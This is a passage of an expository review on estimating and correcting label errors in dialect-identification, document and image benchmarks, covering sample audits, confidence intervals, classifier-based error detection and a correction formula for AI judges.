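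### Finding the texts that need another label

Lopetegui and colleagues call a text a "common example" if it is valid in several varieties of Spanish. By their count, 46% of the 1,762 tweets that three Cubans labelled were common examples, compared with 38% of the Spanish training extracts in DSL-TL.

They tested whether a program could find such tweets when each tweet has only one label. To imitate this, they labelled each common example "Cuban" or "not Cuban" at random, then ranked the tweets by a model's confidence, as they had with the DSL-TL extracts. Common examples made up 66% of the 500 tweets with the lowest confidence. The lowest 1,000 included 73.5% of all the common examples, compared with 58% for a random ranking. Annotators could save some time by checking only these 1,000 tweets, but they would miss about a quarter of the common examples.

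The subject of the tweets affected the ranking. Lopetegui and colleagues collected the tweets during the Cuban protests of July 2021, and a third contained the word *Cuba*. Among the 500 lowest-confidence tweets, the word appeared in 67% of those that were not common examples. Both Cubans and foreigners were writing about the protests, which may have made the word an unreliable cue for the model.

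A tweet counted as a common example when Cubans could not identify its variety. This is weaker evidence than acceptance by speakers from several countries, and a tweet that Cubans recognised as Cuban might also sound natural in Puerto Rico. Lopetegui and colleagues suggest adding annotators from other countries and treating a tweet as common when their judgments overlap.

### Creating the missing labels

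Mekky, El Zeftawy and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Learning and Pseudo-Labeling Improve the Generalization of Multi-Label Arabic Dialect Identification*, tried to supply the labels missing from NADI's training tweets. Human annotation of the roughly 58,000 tweets for nine countries would have cost about $88,000 at the rate the 2024 organisers paid, which was about $1,700 for 1,120 tweets.

A cheap alternative is to train a separate yes-or-no classifier for each country, with that country's tweets as positive examples and all other tweets as negative ones. Mekky and colleagues built 18 such classifiers and asked one native speaker from each of six countries to judge whether sampled tweets were valid in their dialect. The speakers accepted 261 of 311 negative examples (84%) that a classifier had predicted to be positive at some stage of training. They also accepted 12 of the 60 negative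 examples that the classifiers had consistently predicted to be negative.

The smaller figure may matter more. The Egyptian classifier, for instance, consistently rejected about 93% of its negative examples. If even a fifth of those tweets are valid in Egyptian, they account for most of the wrong negative labels, and a check limited to the tweets the classifier did not consistently reject would miss them.

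Mekky and colleagues then created new labels in two ways. They retrained the classifiers with safer negative examples, using only strongly dialectal tweets from countries that do not border the dialect's own country. They also asked GPT-4o, a general-purpose language model, whether each tweet was acceptable in each of the 18 dialects. They took the final labels from the classifiers for tweets that were close to standard Arabic or strongly dialectal, and from GPT-4o for the rest.

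On the 120 development tweets with human labels, the classifiers scored a macro F1 of 0.604, GPT-4o 0.678 and the combination 0.685. With only 120 tweets, a 0.007 difference is weak evidence that the combination is better than GPT-4o alone, especially as Mekky and colleagues chose the rule for combining them after comparing results on the same tweets.

They used the combined labels to train the model LahjatBERT. Two versions used curriculum learning, in which training starts with easier examples and adds harder ones in stages. The test set was 1,000 NADI tweets with human labels for 11 countries.

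| Program | Recall | Macro F1 |
|---|---|---|
| LahjatBERT, no curriculum | 0.697 | 0.680 |
| LahjatBERT, stages based on distance from standard Arabic | 0.764 | 0.690 |
| LahjatBERT, stages based on number of labels | 0.810 | 0.666 |
| Aya-32B, a general language model | 0.645 | 0.545 |
| Best entry from the 2024 competition | 0.569 | 0.524 |
| 2024 baseline | 0.399 | 0.470 |

The created labels were clearly useful, since even the version without a curriculum scored about 0.16 higher than the best competition entry. The curriculum made little difference. The version with the best development score, 0.727, had the lowest test score of the three. The test is more convincing than the one for merged French labels because people judged the tweets directly, so the program could not score well just by reproducing the labelling procedure.

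### Who has to accept a text, and how readily

Multi-label tests need speakers of every variety they cover. Keleg and Magdy could not recruit annotators from all 18 countries in their data. Even with 11 countries, 72 of NADI's 1,050 dialect tweets had no valid label. A tweet with two labels might have four if Omanis and Libyans had read it too. Asking about one country at a time lets researchers add a country later without repeating the earlier work. If annotators must choose one variety from a list, a longer list could change their previous answers.

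Annotators may also be too lenient or too strict. Syrians accepted 475 of the 1,120 NADI tweets and Tunisians only 189. Part of this gap probably reflects real differences between dialects, because those of north-west Africa share less with the others. But Tunisians accepted only 37 of the 75 dialect tweets posted from Tunisia, while Algerians accepted 39 of the same tweets. Egyptians accepted 71 of the 75 from Egypt. The Tunisian annotators were probably too strict, unless many of the tweets from Tunisia were written by people who were not Tunisian.

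Other annotators may accept too many sentences as their own dialect, and Keleg and Magdy cite earlier research in which people did this. In NADI 2024, annotators also differed in how often they answered "maybe", and a tweet counted as valid if one annotator answered "yes" and another answered "maybe". With only three annotators per country, mostly young and educated, one person's habits could change many labels.

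### Acceptable in Brazil or written by a Brazilian

Even perfect annotators would establish only whether a text is acceptable in their variety, not who wrote it. *O jogo começa às nove* is acceptable in both Brazil and Portugal, whichever country its author comes from. The NADI annotators judged whether a speaker of their dialect *could* have written a tweet, so several countries can be correct for the same tweet. If the label is meant to record the author's own variety, there is normally one correct answer, even when the wording does not reveal it.

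Which question matters depends on the purpose. Keleg and colleagues mention using dialect identification to send texts to suitable annotators. For that purpose, any country whose speakers would find a text natural is a good answer. But for finding out where an anonymous author comes from, "Syrian" is the wrong answer for a Lebanese writer, even if the tweet sounds natural in Damascus. The 325 predictions that native speakers accepted in 2023 would then still be errors if the labels gave the authors' dialects correctly. Accuracy would be limited because the wording reveals too little, not because the labels are wrong. Giving several labels would not solve this problem, though a program could usefully estimate a probability for each country.

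A source label is correct about a text's author when the source establishes who wrote the text and which variety that person speaks. This is clearest in the translation collections, where researchers asked people to translate into their own dialects. The Tunisian label on "Where is the station?" is correct about its translator, even though translators from 11 other countries wrote the same sentence.

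A newspaper's country is a correct label for a text if the newspaper's own journalist wrote the text and speaks that country's variety. This condition can fail for republished reports, foreign contributors and quotations. An author's location on social media can be a wrong label for a similar reason, for example when an Egyptian living in Kuwait writes a tweet. But if the condition holds, the newspaper's country is correct even for a sentence with no marker of the variety, and native speakers who unanimously choose another country are wrong about the author. A web address alone cannot show that the condition holds, because researchers would also need to know where the text first appeared and who wrote it.

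## Measuring source-label error with human-checked samples, 2021 to 2026

A benchmark's makers can estimate how many source labels are wrong by having people label a random sample of items and counting how often their labels differ from the source labels. They first need to decide what the labels should describe, since a source label may be right for the writer's country but wrong for the wording of a sentence that has no marker of that country.

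### Drawing the sample and reading the result

Suppose annotators check 200 random sentences and find 50 wrong labels. The estimated label error rate is 25%, with a standard error of √(0.25 × 0.75 / 200), or 3.1 percentage points. A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors in each direction, from about 19% to 31%. If researchers repeated the sampling many times, about 95% of such intervals would contain the rate that the same annotators would find by checking every sentence.

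The interval's width depends on the sample size and hardly at all on the benchmark size, unless the sample is a large part of the benchmark. With 800 sentences and the same 25%, the interval would run from 22% to 28%, so halving the width takes four times as many sentences. The formula fails when errors are very rare. If all 200 labels were right, the interval would have zero width, but a true error rate of up to about 1.5% (3 divided by 200) would still be plausible.

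Confidence intervals are wider for part of a sample than for the whole. In Santhoshkumar's check of the Tamil telephone clips, the listener agreed with only 44.4% of the "unfinished" labels, which Santhoshkumar calls worse than a coin toss. The percentages imply 44 of 99 clips, with an interval of about 35% to 54%. Because that interval includes 50%, the rule behind those labels may not have been worse than chance, though it was clearly poor.

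The sample also has to come from the whole benchmark. In 2015 and 2016, native speakers read only sentences that programs had misclassified. Guo (2026), in *Hard or Mislabeled?*, used ImageNet, a collection of photographs sorted into 1,000 classes, to measure how much such a selection can mislead. Two teams had independently relabelled ImageNet's 50,000 validation images. According to the more recent relabelling, 11.1% of these images' original labels are wrong, compared with 61% for the images that all 66 classifiers in Guo's main group misclassified.

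The error rate also depends on what counts as one item. Lazzaroni, Lasser and Solovev (2026), in *Infini-News*, assigned news websites to countries using evidence such as web addresses, headquarters and contact pages. In a check of 225 sites, 88.8% of the assigned countries were correct. This is a share of websites, so if the mistakes were mostly on sites that publish many articles, the share of articles with the wrong country would be larger than the share of sites. The figure also excludes any errors from republication.

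A sampling interval covers only the error from random sampling. The older of two ImageNet relabellings puts the error rate at 15.7%, and the newer puts it at 11.1%. With 50,000 images, chance could explain only a fraction of a point of that difference. The two relabellings agree on whether the source label is right for 86% of the images. In the older one, people accepted or rejected classes that models had proposed, while in the newer one they marked every noticeable object from scratch. The choice of procedure changed the estimate more than any realistic increase in sample size would.

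### Hiding the source and the label

An annotator who sees that a sentence came from *The New York Times* has a reason to answer "American" before reading it. If the annotator does so, the audit partly compares the source label with itself, and the estimated error rate will probably be too low. Showing annotators the source label can have the same effect.

In Guo's own audit of two other image benchmarks, a single annotator saw each image with its benchmark label and marked the label correct, wrong or unclear. The items included 30 controls, which were images on which the two ImageNet relabellings agreed. The annotator gave a definite answer for 29 of them and never rejected a correct label, but accepted four of the 14 wrong ones. The annotator may have deferred to the displayed label, or may have been unable to tell two similar dog breeds apart.

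Auditors show the label because it saves time. Confirming that a photograph is of a golden retriever is much quicker than choosing from 1,000 classes. But when the only choice is between Brazilian and European Portuguese, hiding the label adds almost no time.

Blind annotators still make mistakes, and three of the 197 answers from Santhoshkumar's listener were wrong. Santhoshkumar found them because all seven AI models he was testing as labellers contradicted the listener, and he agreed with the models on a second hearing. This check would have missed any mistake that even one of the models shared.

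Annotators also need an "unclear" option, and auditors have to report how often annotators chose it. Guo's annotator examined 200 images from ImageNet-A, a benchmark of photographs that an earlier classifier had misclassified, and judged 14 labels wrong, 126 correct and 60 unclear. Leaving out the unclear labels gives an error rate of 10%, with an interval of 5% to 16%. The rate is 7% if all the unclear labels are counted as correct and 37% if all are counted as wrong. An audit of short Portuguese sentences would probably have the same difficulty.

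### Letting a classifier look for the errors

Human checking is slow, so researchers have looked for ways to find wrong labels automatically. The best known is confident learning, which Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang published in 2021. A classifier trains on part of a labelled dataset and predicts labels only for the rest. For each category, the method sets a threshold equal to the classifier's average confidence in that category across the items labelled with it. If a sentence is labelled "British" but the classifier's confidence in "American" exceeds the American threshold, the method counts the label as a likely error.

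Larson and Leach (2026), in *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP*, argue that classifier-based tools for finding label errors fail when the errors are frequent and systematic, because the classifier learns the errors too. RVL-CDIP is a benchmark of 400,000 scanned pages in 16 categories, such as letter, memo and invoice. The pages come from an archive that lawsuits forced American tobacco companies to make public.

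One of Larson and Leach's examples is a placeholder page that reads "IMAGE NOT AVAILABLE ONLINE". It belongs to none of the 16 categories, but most copies are labelled "advertisement". All 45 classifiers they trained on the original labels classified all 54 copies in the test set as advertisements. That prediction matches the label for 43 of the copies, so confident learning would have no basis for flagging them. It could flag the other 11, but its suggested correction would be "advertisement".

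The example suggests that the pattern of errors matters more than their overall frequency. About nine in ten RVL-CDIP labels are right, so a classifier could detect mistakes scattered at random. It cannot detect them when most items of a recognisable type share the same wrong label, which republication can cause. A classifier that has learned to label baseball reports British, for example, would flag the few correctly labelled American.

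The principle works better on ImageNet. Guo ranked the images by 66 classifiers' average confidence in the original label and took roughly the lowest 4%. In this group, 58% of the images had wrong labels, about five times the overall rate, but the group contained only about a fifth of all the wrong labels. Such a ranking helps people choose which items to check first, but it does not show how many errors a benchmark contains.

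### A human review of 400,000 pages

Larson and Leach had seven undergraduate volunteers check every page in RVL-CDIP, which took about two years. The volunteers received pages in batches of 1,000 from one category, with written criteria for that category, and recorded whether each page met them. The project lead reviewed every "no" and "unsure" answer but only a sample of the "yes" answers, so a volunteer's mistake was more likely to go uncorrected if they had accepted a wrong label than if they had rejected a correct one. Agreement on a sample of 1,500 pages, measured by Fleiss' kappa, was 0.74.

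The review found that about 10.5% of the labels were wrong. The table gives the overall result and five of the categories.

| Category | No category fits | A different category fits | Several categories fit | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letter | 15.3% | 15.5% | 0.4% | 31.3% |
| Budget | 4.9% | 8.5% | 3.9% | 17.4% |
| Invoice | 5.8% | 8.5% | 0.6% | 14.9% |
| Memo | 3.1% | 1.7% | 1.1% | 6.0% |
| Resume | 1.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 1.5% |
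| All 16 categories | 5.2% | 3.8% | 1.5% | 10.5% |

Error rates differ twentyfold between letters and resumes, which a single overall rate would not show. The errors are also systematic, since 84% of the corrected letter labels were changed to memo.

The most accurate published model matches 98.8% of the test labels. About 9% of the labels are wrong, not counting pages that fit several categories. If the test pages are typical, the model therefore repeats a wrong label on at least 7.8% of them.

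RVL-CDIP's labels are not source labels in the strict sense. The benchmark's makers took them from the archive's records, and no one documented who had entered them. Larson and Leach think staff at the library that hosted the documents probably did. If so, someone may have classified each document individually to make it easier to find. The 10.5% rate is therefore evidence about labels taken from a catalogue, and the rate for labels inferred from a website could be higher or lower.

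The error rate also depends on definitions that Larson and Leach wrote, because the original release had none. Scanned cheques, for example, appeared under both "budget" and "invoice". Larson and Leach assigned them all to "budget", where they were more common, so every cheque labelled "invoice" counted as an error. This is a sensible way to make the categories consistent, but it means the error rate includes cheques that librarians had not misread.

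The full review also makes it possible to test the accuracy of a sample audit, which is rare. In 2023, Larson and colleagues checked 1,000 training pages from each category and estimated the error rate at 8.1%, not counting pages that fit several categories. By the same definition, the full review found that 9.0% of the training labels were wrong. The sample covered 4% of the pages and produced an estimate within a point of the full result, but the difference was larger than the estimate's sampling error of about 0.4 points. Larson and Leach suggest that people who review a whole category see more borderline pages, and that some patterns become visible only across many documents. They had also revised the criteria along the way.

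The benchmark also has faults that checking labels would not have revealed. Lawyers stamped identification codes on the documents, and these codes appear on 92% of the pages. A classifier that received only features of the codes reached 69% accuracy, and a leading model lost 11.0 points when Larson and Leach removed the codes. The codes are a source cue, since a document's type does not depend on them. About 35% of the test pages also have a duplicate or near-duplicate in the training set, counting forms that differ only in what someone filled in.

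### Model-made labels in E-Waste-Bench

Many recent datasets replace source labels with labels from an AI model, or combine the two. *E-Waste-Bench* (Lobandi, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) contains photographs of data-centre hardware, such as drives and power supplies, for teaching programs to sort used parts for resale or recycling. Most of the photographs came from shops, auction sites and other websites. A model that can interpret images assigned each training photograph to one of 24 classes. When the model could not classify a photograph, the label came from the website's category for the part or from an older collection's label.

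For the test set, Lobandi and colleagues drew 10,000 photographs, balanced across the classes that the model had assigned. Eight annotators labelled 9,900 of them, and the other 100 served as controls. Each annotator saw the main object outlined, with three suggested classes, and could also answer that the photograph showed none of the 24 classes. The scores cover only the 9,761 photographs whose answers settled on one class or on "none".

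The labels were still uncertain after this effort. Two annotators gave the same answer for 74.0% of the 1,057 photographs that both had labelled, and an annotator who saw a photograph again about 200 tasks later repeated the earlier answer 84.0% of the time. More than half of the disagreement between annotators was about whether a photograph showed any of the 24 classes.

The model-made label matched the human one for roughly 66% of the photographs in the test set, compared with 74.0% agreement between two people. Annotators had marked 21% of the photographs "none", and the model had given about four in five of these a class. Excluding the photographs marked "none" raises the model's agreement to 77.9%.

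The human labels are not fully independent of the models, because models supplied the three suggestions given to annotators. One of these models had also labelled the training set, and it later scored 66.2% on the test, higher than any program trained on its labels. A model that took no part in building the dataset scored 59.8%. Some of the gap between these two models may come from annotators accepting the first model's suggestions.

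The 66% figure is also not an estimate for the whole dataset, because Lobandi and colleagues deliberately took up to a quarter of each class from photographs on which the models disagreed with each other or with the source category. This is a good way to build a demanding test, but an auditor who samples this way has to weight the results. Suppose disputed items make up 5% of a benchmark and 25% of the sample, and annotators reject 60% of the labels on disputed items and 10% of the rest. The error rate is 22.5% in the sample, but 0.05 × 60% + 0.95 × 10%, or 12.5%, in the benchmark.

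E-Waste-Bench also shows how memorised mistakes can raise a program's score when the test set has the same kind of labels as the training set. The collection contained near-duplicates of 37% of the test photographs, and Lobandi and colleagues normally kept these near-duplicates out of the training data. When they let them in, accuracy rose by 3.0 points measured against model-made test labels, but by less than 0.1 points against human labels. A program that has seen a near-duplicate can repeat its label, right or wrong, which helps most when the test label comes from the same model and has the same mistake.

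### Correcting an AI judge's count

Researchers can also show a model an item with its label and ask whether the label is right, which costs much less than asking people. The share of labels the model flags as wrong is not the label error rate, because the model misses some wrong labels and flags some correct ones.

If people have checked a sample, researchers can correct for both kinds of mistake. Let q be the share of all labels that the judge flags, TPR the share of wrong labels that it flags, and FPR the share of correct labels that it flags. If a share e of the labels are wrong, then

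q = TPR × e + FPR × (1 − e)

and solving for e gives

e = (q − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

Suppose a judge flags 200 of 1,000 labels, and the human-checked sample shows that it flags 70% of wrong labels and 10% of correct ones. The estimated share of wrong labels is (0.20 − 0.10) / (0.70 − 0.10), or about 17%. If 167 labels are wrong, the judge would flag about 117 of them and 83 of the 833 correct ones, for a total of 200.

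The estimate becomes unstable when the judge can barely tell wrong labels from correct ones. TPR − FPR is then close to zero, and dividing by it magnifies small errors in the other numbers. Guo used two judges, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, and counted a label as flagged when both rejected it. One set of images came from ImageNet-A and the other from ImageNet-Hard, a benchmark of images that an earlier model misclassified. The ImageNet-Hard set included only images that the benchmark took from sources other than ImageNet, mostly sketches. The FPR values below follow from the precision and recall that Guo reports.

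| | ImageNet-Hard, other sources | ImageNet-A |
|---|---|---|
| Labels the judges flagged (q) | 30.5% of 275 | 4.0% of 600 |
| Wrong labels according to the annotator | 41% of 143 (interval 33% to 48%) | 10% of 140 (interval 5% to 16%) |
| Share of those wrong labels flagged (TPR) | 65% | 7% |
| Share of correct labels flagged (FPR) | about 8% | about 2% |
| Corrected estimate | 39% (interval 30% to 49%) | 43% (interval 16% to 70%) |

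For ImageNet-A, the judges had flagged only one of the 14 labels that the annotator rejected. If they had flagged two, the corrected estimate would have been about 19% instead of 43%, and if they had flagged three, about 12%. Guo calls the 43% unstable and relies on the annotator's 10%.

The correction added little for ImageNet-Hard. The corrected estimate agrees with the annotator's 41%, but partly because the correction used the annotator's answers to measure the judges' mistakes. Its interval is also wider than the one from the human labels alone, even though the judges checked almost twice as many images. A judge is more useful when it is accurate and has checked far more items than people have.

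The judges' TPR and FPR must also be measured on the same kind of items as those being audited. Guo tested the correction on 323 images from ImageNet-Hard with a known label error rate of 32.4%. Using the judges' TPR and FPR on randomly chosen ImageNet images, the estimate matched this rate exactly. Using their TPR and FPR on two sets of images that classifiers had failed on, the estimates were 5.8% and 14.1%. When Guo applied TPR and FPR from ImageNet images to ImageNet-A, the estimates ranged from 0% to 3%, well below the annotator's figure.

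The same formula can correct a human annotator's count. Guo's annotator rejected 10 of the 14 wrong labels among the controls and none of the correct ones. Dividing the 41% for ImageNet-Hard by 10/14 raises it to 57%. The interval is 40% to 90%, so 14 wrong labels are evidently too few for a precise correction.

### How much of a Portuguese corpus is Brazilian?

Classifiers of language variety can also be used to check source labels. In *Fine PT-PT Web*, Vinagre, Guerra and colleagues (2026) built a corpus of European Portuguese from pages in the Portuguese Web Archive to train language models. They removed pages with a .br domain or a marker such as "/pt-br" in the address, and kept those under .com, .net and other general domains. Limiting the corpus to .pt would have discarded a lot of European Portuguese.

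Vinagre and colleagues ran two classifiers on the finished corpus to find out how much Brazilian text remained. One labelled 13.6% of it Brazilian and the other 17.1%. They describe the classifiers as independent and take the results as evidence that their filtering worked.

The classifiers are not independent, because both were trained on versions of the same source-labelled dataset. *VeraCruz Dataset* describes roughly 190 million texts sorted into Portuguese, Brazilian and other by web address. Carmo (2026) trained the first classifier on about six million of these texts (*fasttext-euptvid*), and bastao trained the second on 500,000 (*PeroVazPT-BR Classifier*). If a Lisbon site republished Brazilian articles, both classifiers could have learned to label such articles European, and their agreement would not reveal the mistake.

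A text's topic can cause errors in the opposite direction. The classifier labels one of Carmo's examples, *O presidente Lula viajou para Brasília ontem à noite* ("President Lula travelled to Brasília last night"), as Brazilian with 98% confidence, so a report from Portugal about Brazilian politics might count as Brazilian text in the corpus.

Both classifiers make many mistakes when tested on human-verified labels. Carmo compared them on DSL-TL and on a set of sentences that people had translated for a particular country. He also included PtVId, a language model that another team released in 2025. It too learned from texts labelled by source, but its makers hid names and places during training so that it would have to rely on wording. The scores are F1 for European Portuguese.

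| Program | DSL-TL | Translated sentences |
|---|---|---|
| PtVId | 0.745 | 0.761 |
| Carmo's classifier | 0.720 | 0.763 |
| PeroVaz | 0.644 | 0.631 |

PeroVaz matched 94.6% of the labels in its maker's evaluation. This accuracy is not directly comparable with its F1 score on DSL-TL, and some of DSL-TL's labels are doubtful. But the gap is large enough to suggest that agreement with web addresses is a poor guide to how well the program recognises wording.

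The 13.6% establishes little by itself because the error rates of Carmo's classifier on this corpus are unknown. Under the judge correction, if the classifier correctly labels 90% of Brazilian texts but also labels 10% of European ones Brazilian, the true share of Brazilian texts is 4.5%. If it correctly labels 70% of Brazilian texts and mislabels only 2% of European ones, the true share is 17%.

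Some evidence supports a more favourable reading. *Portuguese variety identification* (2026), Carmo's account of building the classifier, reports that it labelled only 18.0% of Portuguese pages from a general web collection as European. The same classifier labelled 86.4% of the filtered corpus as European. Even a mediocre classifier would be unlikely to produce such a difference if the two collections were alike. However, much of the difference probably comes from the choice of a Portuguese archive, and Vinagre and colleagues did not run the classifiers on the archive before filtering.

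Native speakers could estimate the Brazilian share by reading 200 random documents without seeing their addresses. If they judged 15% to be Brazilian, the 95% confidence interval would be about 10% to 20%. This estimate would not depend on what either classifier had learned.

### Training on source labels and testing on human ones

Training needs far more labelled items than testing, so researchers can train on source labels and pay people to label only the test set. Carmo's classifier shows that this can work. Trained entirely on labels taken from web addresses, it nearly matched PtVId on DSL-TL and processed text more than 200 times as fast. It also found European Portuguese text that a filter based on addresses would have missed. Of the 19 pages he lists as examples of European Portuguese, 12 are outside .pt, although a few of the addresses look like spam.

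A human-verified test set can be fairly small. If a model is right on 75% of 1,000 verified items, the 95% interval for its true accuracy is about 2.7 points either way. With 20,000 source-labelled items, the interval would shrink to 0.6 points, but it would be for measured accuracy, which can differ from true accuracy by as much as the label error rate. If more than about 3% of the source labels are wrong, the smaller test is usually safer. At the rates Zampieri and colleagues paid for DSL-TL, labelling 1,000 extracts would cost $120 to $200 before fees.

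Testing a program against human labels can show what it has learned from bad training labels but does not correct it. Lobandi and colleagues trained five programs, each from a different starting model, on labels produced by another model. All five scored between 63.5% and 65.0%, just below the model that produced the labels. Lobandi and colleagues suspect that errors in the training labels limited the scores more than the programs' design did. Cormack and Kołcz found that spam filters can be more accurate than the labels they learn from, but this is harder when the errors follow a pattern.

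Model selection is another weak point. Researchers usually train several versions of a model and keep the one that does best on a separate validation set. In E-Waste-Bench that set has model-made labels, so the selection favours the version that best imitates the labelling model, including its mistakes. Setting aside a few hundred human-verified items for validation would avoid the problem but leave fewer items for the test.

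Human labelling does not remove source cues, so the test items also need to come from new sources. On E-Waste-Bench, accuracy fell from 64.3% to 42.1% on marketplace and auction photographs, which most resemble the used parts a recycler would see. Programs trained on RVL-CDIP page images alone lost up to 28 points on documents from outside the tobacco archive, while those that read the text lost three or four.

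For some targets, human-verified labels are less reliable than source labels. Part of ImageNet-Hard comes from ObjectNet, whose contributors photographed objects they had been asked to find, often from odd angles. The label records what the photographer was holding or looking at. Guo's annotator rejected about two thirds of the 32 ObjectNet labels that received a definite answer, but Guo points out that some of those objects may have been impossible to recognise. A test of whether a program can identify the object should keep the photographer's label, even if no annotator would agree with it.
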